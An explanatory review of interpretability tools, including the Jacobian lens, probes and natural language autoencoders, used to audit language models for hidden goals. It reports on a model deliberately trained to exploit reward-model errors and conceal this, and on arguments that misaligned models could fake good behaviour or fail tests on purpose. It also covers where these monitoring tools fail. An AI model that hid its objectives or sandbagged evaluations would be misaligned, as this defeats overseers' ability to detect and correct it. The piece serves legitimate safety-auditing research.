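# Unmentioned concepts in language model activations and the search for hidden goals

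## Activations, concepts and hidden goals

Activations are the intermediate numbers a large language model computes as it produces text. They often encode concepts that appear in neither the model's input nor its output. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, can now identify some of these unmentioned concepts. Safety auditors hope to use them to find out whether a model has hidden goals.

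In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic model a message from a user who says they have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that all their pain is gone. They examined the model's activations at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", well before the user asks for anything. They used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. The top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When they changed the dose to 1,000 mg, a standard one, the lens listed "safely", "safe" and "maximum" at the same position. In the base model, which is the same model before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

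The two prompts differ only in the dose, so alarming words in the message cannot explain the readout. Ten prompts in which users innocently describe hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, gave a similar contrast between the assistant and its base model. Ten is a small sample, and the researchers chose in advance which danger words to count. But Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a different method. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they varied the dose in a sentence about Tylenol and back pain and measured the activations just before the answer. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the pattern for "calm" weakened as the dose became life-threatening.

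### From text to concept directions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("crookedly" ends in the pieces "ook" and "edly"). Each token passes through a stack of layers, which are successive stages of the calculation. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the bottom of the stack, this list encodes little more than which token is present. At the top, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Anything the model works out about the drug, the dose and the user must build up in the layers between, partly from information that those layers fetch from earlier positions.

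A single number in this list rarely means anything to a person, so researchers look for a concept direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list whose strength tracks one concept. Sofroniew and colleagues built directions for 171 emotion words by having the model write 1,200 short stories for each. To get the direction for "afraid", for example, they averaged the activations over the "afraid" stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. These directions also contained patterns unrelated to emotion, so they used neutral text to find and remove them. Any direction built from examples has this problem, because it picks up whatever else the examples share.

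A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a yes or no answer. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. In a control task, the probe is trained on the same words with random labels. If it learns these as easily as it learns the concept, researchers can learn little about the model from it.

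Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to choose a concept beforehand. It is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of features from a list of thousands, with only a few active at once. People then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

These methods all observe activations, but researchers can also intervene by changing an activation and letting the rest of the calculation run. If *h* is the activation and *v* a concept direction, steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, then used each activity's wins and losses to give it a rating like a chess player's. Steering with the "blissful" direction on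 the words that described an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is evidence that the directions have a causal effect in the model, at least on the preferences it states.

### Judgements, intermediate results and standing objectives

The danger words in the Tylenol case represent a judgement about the context. Other unmentioned concepts are plans and intermediate results that the model works with. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. They also found the planned rhyme in a rhyming couplet before the model had written the line that ends in it.

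A model may never use some of these concepts in its answer. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda gives the example of a model reading a sentence about Michael Jordan. When it reaches the name, it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and much else, before it is clear from the text which fact will be relevant. An auditor who correctly detected "Chicago" in the activations would be wrong to look for a motive behind it.

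A standing objective, by contrast, would shape behaviour across many tasks, so it might show up whatever the prompt. The best-known candidate comes from a model that researchers built to have one. Developers commonly train assistants using a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement and scores answers, and training reinforces the answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant could learn to exploit them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams trained a model to exploit such mistakes and never admit it. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to that model, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout at the start of its answers, even on neutral prompts like "What is 17 times 23?". In a comparison model without the implanted aim, neither word appeared on any prompt.

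A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked. The makers of a model organism know what the flaw is, so they can check an auditor's findings. But Nanda thinks that implanting a flaw through training tends to disturb the model's internals, for example by leaving the subject of the training active everywhere. If the concept "reward" is active while such a model works on a multiplication problem, it could reflect the model's aim or be left over from the text it was trained on.

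The reason to examine a model's activations is that the alternatives, testing its behaviour and questioning it, are weak. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* compares ordinary safety testing to King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how well his daughters professed to love him. Two of them understood the test and flattered him. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a system with misaligned goals could behave well, or fail a safety-relevant test on purpose, when that serves those goals. Questioning the model is no more reliable. The reward-seeking model at first admitted quite readily that it wanted high scores, and it stopped because its makers trained it to stop. Tests and interviews both judge a model by its outputs, which training shapes most directly. Activations provide a different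 kind of evidence, but it is harder to interpret.

### Decodable, reportable, used

"The model has the concept *unsafe*" can mean that the concept is decodable, so some method can recover it from the activations. It can also mean that the concept is reportable, so the model would name it if asked the right question. Or it can mean that the model's behaviour depends on the concept, so changing the concept changes what the model does. A readout is enough to show that a concept is decodable, but showing that behaviour depends on it requires an intervention.

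Decodability and dependence differ because an activation holds a great deal of information, which a probe will extract whether or not any later layer reads it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, demonstrated this in tiny models trained on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting that information from the residual stream did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the single link the models use to look up a closing bracket's partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, against about one point for a random link. Further interventions suggested that the deleted directions help to set up the lookup, so calling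 them unused would be too strong.

The same gap appears in a full-sized model and with a concept closer to an auditor's concerns. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the probe's direction into SAE features. The model's answer was also sensitive to some of the features that the probe weighted heavily, and removing these flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe weighted flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The 13 to 27 per cent is partly a result of the selection method, because the researchers chose those features for their sensitivity, and on held-out statements the contrast shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5.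 The 6 per cent matters more, because it means an auditor could delete the features that a good truth probe relies on most and leave almost every answer unchanged.

A model's activations can also contain the correct answer when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in about 74 per cent of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2 per cent expected by chance.

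Failure to decode a concept from a model's activations also proves little about whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, the parts of the image that contained objects influenced the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count well, but it no longer influenced anything. An auditor who relies on probes may therefore find information that has no effect on the model's output and miss information that does.

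Reportability falls somewhere between the two, and it varies with the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable from the activations in every case. So a model can use one representation of a fact to answer questions about a text and another to continue it, and a readout alone doesn't show whether the model is using the representation it detects for the task at hand. The test used only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly uniform across them.

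By this standard, the Tylenol readout shows that the judgement can be decoded, but not what the judgement does. The comparison with the base model is also a reason for caution, because in these examples the base model gave similar answers without the early danger words. A sensible answer therefore does not generally require them.

A model's answer can also depend on a concept without the model having a goal related to it. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows that the answer depends on "spider", but not that the model has a goal concerning spiders. Attributing a goal to a model means claiming that its behaviour tends towards some outcome across varied situations, including new ones. The researchers who built the reward-seeking model used this kind of evidence to argue for its objective. They taught it about 52 invented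 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the remaining five, and the only thing connecting all these habits was what it had learned about reward models. Reading "reward" from the model's activations could have suggested where to look, but would not have provided this behavioural evidence.

### Errors and how to count them

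An auditor's detector can fail by flagging a case that lacks the property sought (a false positive) or by missing one that has it (a false negative). Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and thinks it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Gurnee and colleagues worry about false negatives, because a misaligned habit might become so well practised that it bypasses the concepts their lens can read.

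Detectors are often evaluated by their AUC, the probability that they score a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and compared it with another interpretability method's classifications, obtaining an AUC of 0.853. This measures how well the score agrees with the other method, since there was no independent record of when the model recognised a test.

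An AUC also doesn't account for how rare the positives are. The other method flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions. With an AUC of 0.85, an auditor could set a threshold that catches about three quarters of those 198 and wrongly flags about a fifth of the rest. That would produce about 150 correct alarms and nearly 19,000 false ones.

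## Reading single words from an activation

A language model converts its final residual stream into token scores in two steps. It rescales the numbers (normalisation), then multiplies them by its unembedding matrix, *W_U*, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, with higher scores producing larger numbers.

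In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied the same procedure to activations from earlier layers, skipping the remaining layers. This method, the logit lens, works well near the end of a model because layers only add to the residual stream, so a state a few layers from the end already resembles the final one. It can fail in earlier layers, where the model may store a concept along a different direction from the one its output step uses. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a question whose answer, "red", depends on working out that the planet is Mars. The logit lens listed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before about 58 per cent of the model's depth.

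The tuned lens, a later method, corrects for this by training a linear map and a constant for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The linear map mixes the numbers in the activation in fixed proportions. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps towards it. On the Mars question, its top word was "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onwards. In the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant, which is the same for every input. Nanda attributes the tuned lens's weakness at showing steps to regression, which captures whatever tends to go with an activation, including conclusions that the later layers have yet to compute.

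### From small changes to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, measures cause and effect instead. It starts with the residual stream *h* at one layer and one token position. A slight change to one number in *h* can alter the final-layer state at that position and every later one, once the remaining layers have run. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in the final state changes with each number in *h*. In practice, software computes these rates by working backwards through the network, as it does in training. Multiplying the table by a small change in *h* gives an estimate of the resulting change in the final state.

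A table from one prompt reflects what the model does with a concept in that prompt. In the question about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" should make the model more likely to say "eight". Across many other texts, the more consistent effect would be that the model becomes more likely to say "spider" at some point. To keep the general tendency and lose the particular use, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over starting positions, over all later positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resembled the model's original training text. This gives one matrix for each layer:

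*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over passages and over positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Reading an activation then takes a multiplication by *J*, followed by the model's own output step:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W_U* norm(*J* *h*))

If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves *h* as it was, the formula gives the logit lens.

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, *h* = (0.2, 0.9), and that the vocabulary has only two words, with output weights of (1, 0) for "orange" and (0, 1) for "wall". Suppose also that the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. This example leaves out the normalisation. The logit lens ignores the swap and applies the weights to *h* directly, so "orange" scores 0.2 and "wall" scores 0.9. The J-lens accounts for the swap by applying the weights to *J* *h* = (0.9, 0.2), so "orange" scores 0.9 and "wall" scores 0.2. The softmax then gives "orange" a share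 of e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.2), or about 67 per cent.

The lens averages over many contexts and over later positions as well as the current one, so this 67 per cent is not the probability that the model will say "orange" next. Nanda points out that versions of the lens that count only the current position do only mildly better than the logit lens on the researchers' tests, so most of the measured improvement comes from including later positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the strongest effects come from a small share of position pairs, mainly a position's effect on itself and effects that involve a few particular positions. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

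To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and larger on foreign-language prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. Even when averaged over only ten passages, the J-lens beat both older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best at that task but the worst at recovering the intermediate concepts.

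### Swapping words and the J-space

The product *W_U* *J* has one row per token. Each row is the concept direction for one word at one layer, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. In the toy case, the vector for "orange" is (0, 1) and the vector for "wall" is (1, 0), so the activation (0.2, 0.9) contains 0.9 of "orange" and 0.2 of "wall". To swap the words, a researcher exchanges these amounts, which changes the activation to (0.9, 0.2), and the J-lens now ranks "wall" first. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and the swap leaves everything outside the two word directions unchanged.

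In one test, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the activations at every token position, the model answered "Rugby". They ran similar tests in 14 categories, using replacement words that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The swaps reliably moved those words towards the top of the ranking.

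This result is not very surprising, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on output words, so moving along one of them ought to change the word. It would be more informative to test whether other directions that encode the same concept work equally well. That test requires a way to divide a concept's representation into a part that the lens can capture and a part that it can't.

An activation can be divided into a J-space part and a remainder. At each layer, the J-space consists of all the points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. The number of vectors is limited because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the difference between the two. Every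 layer has a J-space, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a range of layers. Its contents are more useful at some layers than at others. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found meaningful contents from about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth. Below that range the readouts are mostly noise, and above it they shift to the next token. Even within the range, the J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

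To get a concept's direction without using the lens, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a direction typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance. They then repeated the swaps with the J-space part and the remainder separately, counting a trial as a success if the replacement word was among the model's five most likely answers. Swaps succeeded in 59 per cent of trials with the J-space part, 5 per cent with the remainder and 88 per cent with pure J-lens vectors. When the researchers stopped the remainder from feeding back into the J-space at later layers, its success rate fell to zero.

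So when the model names the concept, its answer depends almost entirely on the small part of the representation that the lens can describe. However, the researchers rescaled every change to the same strength, which made the J-space part larger relative to the remainder than it is in a normal activation. The comparison therefore shows which directions affect the answer, but not how much each part affects it at its natural size.

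A word in the J-space can also affect what the model reports without making it output the word immediately. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model read this message, the model mentioned lightning only at the point in its answer where it named the thought. The model reported the added concept in most trials.

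The researchers also tested whether one swap would work for several questions. They took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and made the same swap of "France" for "China" in the activation each time. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the right answer for the new word ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed more often when the original word was only weakly present in the activation, and number words did worst. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers. A failed swap is consistent with either explanation, so it is weak evidence that a concept plays no part in an answer.

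### Computations that bypass the J-space

In the experiment with Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not change the language of the continuation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could also still notice a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readout in these tasks, but in other cases a model uses information that never appears there.

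They demonstrated this with eleven passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage in the same format, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but the lens showed essentially no numbers while the model read, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one of the passages. The model answered "46", or "65" after the same swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at still more positions, although the model never wrote one, and the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

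The model must have had some record of line length in all three tasks, but this record reached the J-space only when a question required it. An auditor could bring a missing concept into the readout by asking a suitable question, but then couldn't tell whether the concept would have appeared without the question.

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They spared any word the model was already likely to say next, so that the removal would disrupt its internal work and not its ability to say the word. Even with the widest band, the model kept its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding answers in a given text. Its accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Its performance on translation, summarising,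 analogies, simple code-breaking and sonnet writing fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that when the model writes down an intermediate result, it doesn't have to hold that result in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks "automatic" if they survive the removal of the J-space and "flexible" if they suffer, by analogy with human habits and deliberate thought. These labels are hard to apply in advance. Removal badly hurt performance on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions about facts. They say that they can't predict whether a given task will use the J-space, and they allow that "automatic" may mean little more than that a task survives its removal. This is a practical problem for an auditor, who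 would need to know beforehand whether the lens can reveal the kind of behaviour under suspicion.

### Replications on other models

Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic asked him to review the paper, sent him a draft in advance, and published his review with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. For the review, Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They used 25 passages of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each because those tokens had unusually large activations. A coding agent did much of the work from the paper alone. They also built a trial lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using only four passages, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips.

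Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping words had only a weak effect on what the model named. The lens recovered intermediate concepts from foreign-language prompts and misspellings, and swaps in the foreign-language prompts also worked. Instructions to keep a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the readout. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks may be due to experimental error or the weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so he does not count those results as evidence of a separate intermediate step. The layers also divided less cleanly than in Sonnet 4.5, forming four or five overlapping bands instead of the three that Gurnee and colleagues had found.

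*small models have a global workspace*, a preregistered test on much smaller models, applied Anthropic's code to two versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and three Qwen3 models from 2025, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Together, the two GPT-2 models answered 22 two-step questions correctly, and the lens could read the intermediate concept in 13 of them. Swapping that concept for another never produced the corresponding answer or even moved it into the top five. In the Qwen3 models, the same swap changed the answer in 3 of 8, 11 of 28 and 18 of 37 cases. The highest rate came from a base model with no assistant training.

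In the GPT-2 models, the concept could be decoded but had no demonstrated effect on the answer. These models got at most 17 per cent of the questions right, so they may have reached the few correct answers by loose association, without using the intermediate step. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen3, because the larger GPT-2 has more than half as many parameters as the smallest Qwen3 and answered a higher share of the questions correctly. The two families also differ in training data, architecture and tokens, and the test can't separate these causes. An auditor who moves to a new kind of model would need to check that swaps work there before drawing strong conclusions from the lens.

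Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the lens on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They gave it prompts containing falsehoods and studied 25 cases in which it went along with the falsehood although the lens could detect the correct answer in its middle layers. Removing the J-lens vector of the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random direction, or the vector of an unrelated word or the correct word, restored it in none. This is causal evidence from another model, but it supports only a modest claim, because removing a word's direction makes the model less likely to say that word, and the correct answer may have been the next most likely. The method also worked with directions taken from the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, so the result doesn't show that the Jacobian is necessary.

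*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that run the same layers several times. In one of these, Huginn, the lens worked across only about two of the repeated passes. Beyond that, it still produced words, but they no longer reflected the model's state. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page, where anyone can try the method, has added ten models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, so many more such tests are now possible.

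### Gaps and ambiguities in the word list

The J-lens shows little in roughly the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues could not say whether those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents evidence that the second explanation is at least partly right. The R-lens changes the backwards calculation so that fewer errors build up before it reaches the early layers. Given a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did not list it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. Most of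 the concepts it finds early also appear in the J-lens at later layers, so it helps more with tracing when a concept arises than with detecting whether the concept is present.

Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to a human reader. They could be noise from the averaging or real concepts that have no one-word name. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure how common these readouts are. *WorkspaceBench*, a set of 3,356 questions in 27 groups, tests more broadly how well such tools recover a model's intermediate results.

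A readable word can also mislead, because the lens tends to list groups of related words. After the model had read the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words already read at any one point. A word may therefore appear because it belongs to the current topic, and several related words may together represent one broader idea. If "reward" appears alongside "prize" and "bonus", an auditor should count the three words as one piece of evidence.

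The lens can also name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The R-lens has the same restriction because it uses the same vocabulary and changes only which directions stand out, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows. What an auditor can see therefore depends partly on how a model's makers divided text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. When the model read ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and puns, Nanda and colleagues found tokens for phrases like "what does this mean" and "this sentence" in the readout. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The evidence is preliminary, with two prompts for each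 kind of text, but a lens on a model without such tokens could not have listed these phrases.

Finally, the readout is a list of words without any grammar, so the reader has to guess how they fit together. This is easy with "spider", "legs" and "eight", but harder with the words that interest auditors. In the audits by Gurnee and colleagues, "fake" appeared when one model read fabricated search results and when another was about to fabricate a software bug, so the word alone does not show whether a model has recognised a deception or is about to commit one.

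## Turning an activation into sentences

Two other methods produce full sentences instead of a list of words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free-form description of an activation, and an activation oracle answers questions about it. Both consist of language models, which can write fluent text whether or not the activation supports it, so both are prone to confabulation, meaning statements with no basis in the activation or the input text.

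### Training an NLA

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used ordinary English as the code. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both begin as copies of the target model, the one under study.

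The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At one reserved position, they replace the numbers that would normally represent the token with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages without seeing the text the target model was reading. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and then a learned linear map with a constant turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

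The untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. So the researchers gave both models a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each one by listing the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains.

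After the warm start, the researchers trained the two models together to reduce the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstructor's estimate. The loss adds up the squared differences between them. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation:

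share of variance recovered = 1 − loss / error of guessing the average

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the share of error removed is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction would give 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which gradually brings its estimates closer to the original activations. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words, and the error can't be backpropagated through that choice. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward based on how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the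 style it learned in the warm start.

For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over neighbouring positions, but this diluted concepts that were strong at only one position.

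### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, even if the text is false or unreadable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. With the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their order reduced the variance recovered only slightly. So the reconstructor relies mostly on what the descriptions mean, though a false description can still help it.

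Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names a king the text never mentions could still bring the reconstructor close to the right activation, and training would then reward the false name.

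*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own description matched it better than one from another conversation. Denamganaï then changed one claim in each description to something absent from the conversation. The original matched the activation better than the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test treats the original descriptions as true, so any errors in them would make the comparison less clear.

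A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from an NLA for a Qwen model. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But the reconstruction held up when the text was paraphrased and became much worse when its content words were masked, so the reconstruction score depends mainly on the gist of the text.

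Dingeto also trained NLAs on small models and invented data, where every fact could be checked. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. The verbaliser made false statements that its reconstructor relied on but an independently trained reconstructor could not use. The paraphrase tests on the Claude NLAs don't rule out such codes, because a paraphrase changes the wording of a false claim but keeps the claim itself, which carries the information.

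The warm start also affects what the descriptions contain. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) asked what would happen if Claude's guesses were confabulations. Zhang and Turner found that different warm starts produced similar reconstruction accuracy but descriptions that differed in plausibility, according to Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. More training does not always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing used descriptions to identify the period in which a book was written and the techniques a model might have used on mathematics problems. Results on both tasks improved early in training and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving.

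### How often the descriptions are wrong

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. False claims were frequent, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training while reconstruction improved.

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, while a supposed quotation from the text is a claim about a detail. The NLA's output also included the false claim that this text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals. Most false claims, like this one, were at least loosely related to the text.

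The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions for their themes and give a specific claim more weight if it recurs. But neighbouring activations hold similar information and the same verbaliser reads them all, so the verbaliser could also repeat a mistake.

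In a third check, they deleted one claim at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were noisy in individual texts, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim. The differences also make the flat error rate puzzling, since training should favour the claims that help most. Related false claims may help enough that training doesn't remove them.

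Lek and colleagues examined four released NLAs for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the NLAs' claims. When they trained new NLAs on three open models, this share rose as reconstruction improved. In the Claude NLAs the rate stayed flat, though the models and the methods of judging were also different. One source text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which share only some of the real name's letters. But the descriptions also contained a lot of correct information. Another model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

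The judge counted a claim as unsupported if the text neither stated nor implied it, so even an accurate report of an unmentioned concept could be counted as unsupported. The 75 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an NLA is wrong about the things an auditor is looking for.

These measurements all concern claims about the input text, so they don't show how often an NLA is right about what the model thinks, plans or believes. Reading the text is enough to check whether it concerns Korean records, but not whether the model suspects that its user is lying. Themes may also be more reliable than details in claims about the model's thoughts, plans or beliefs, but the experiments did not test this.

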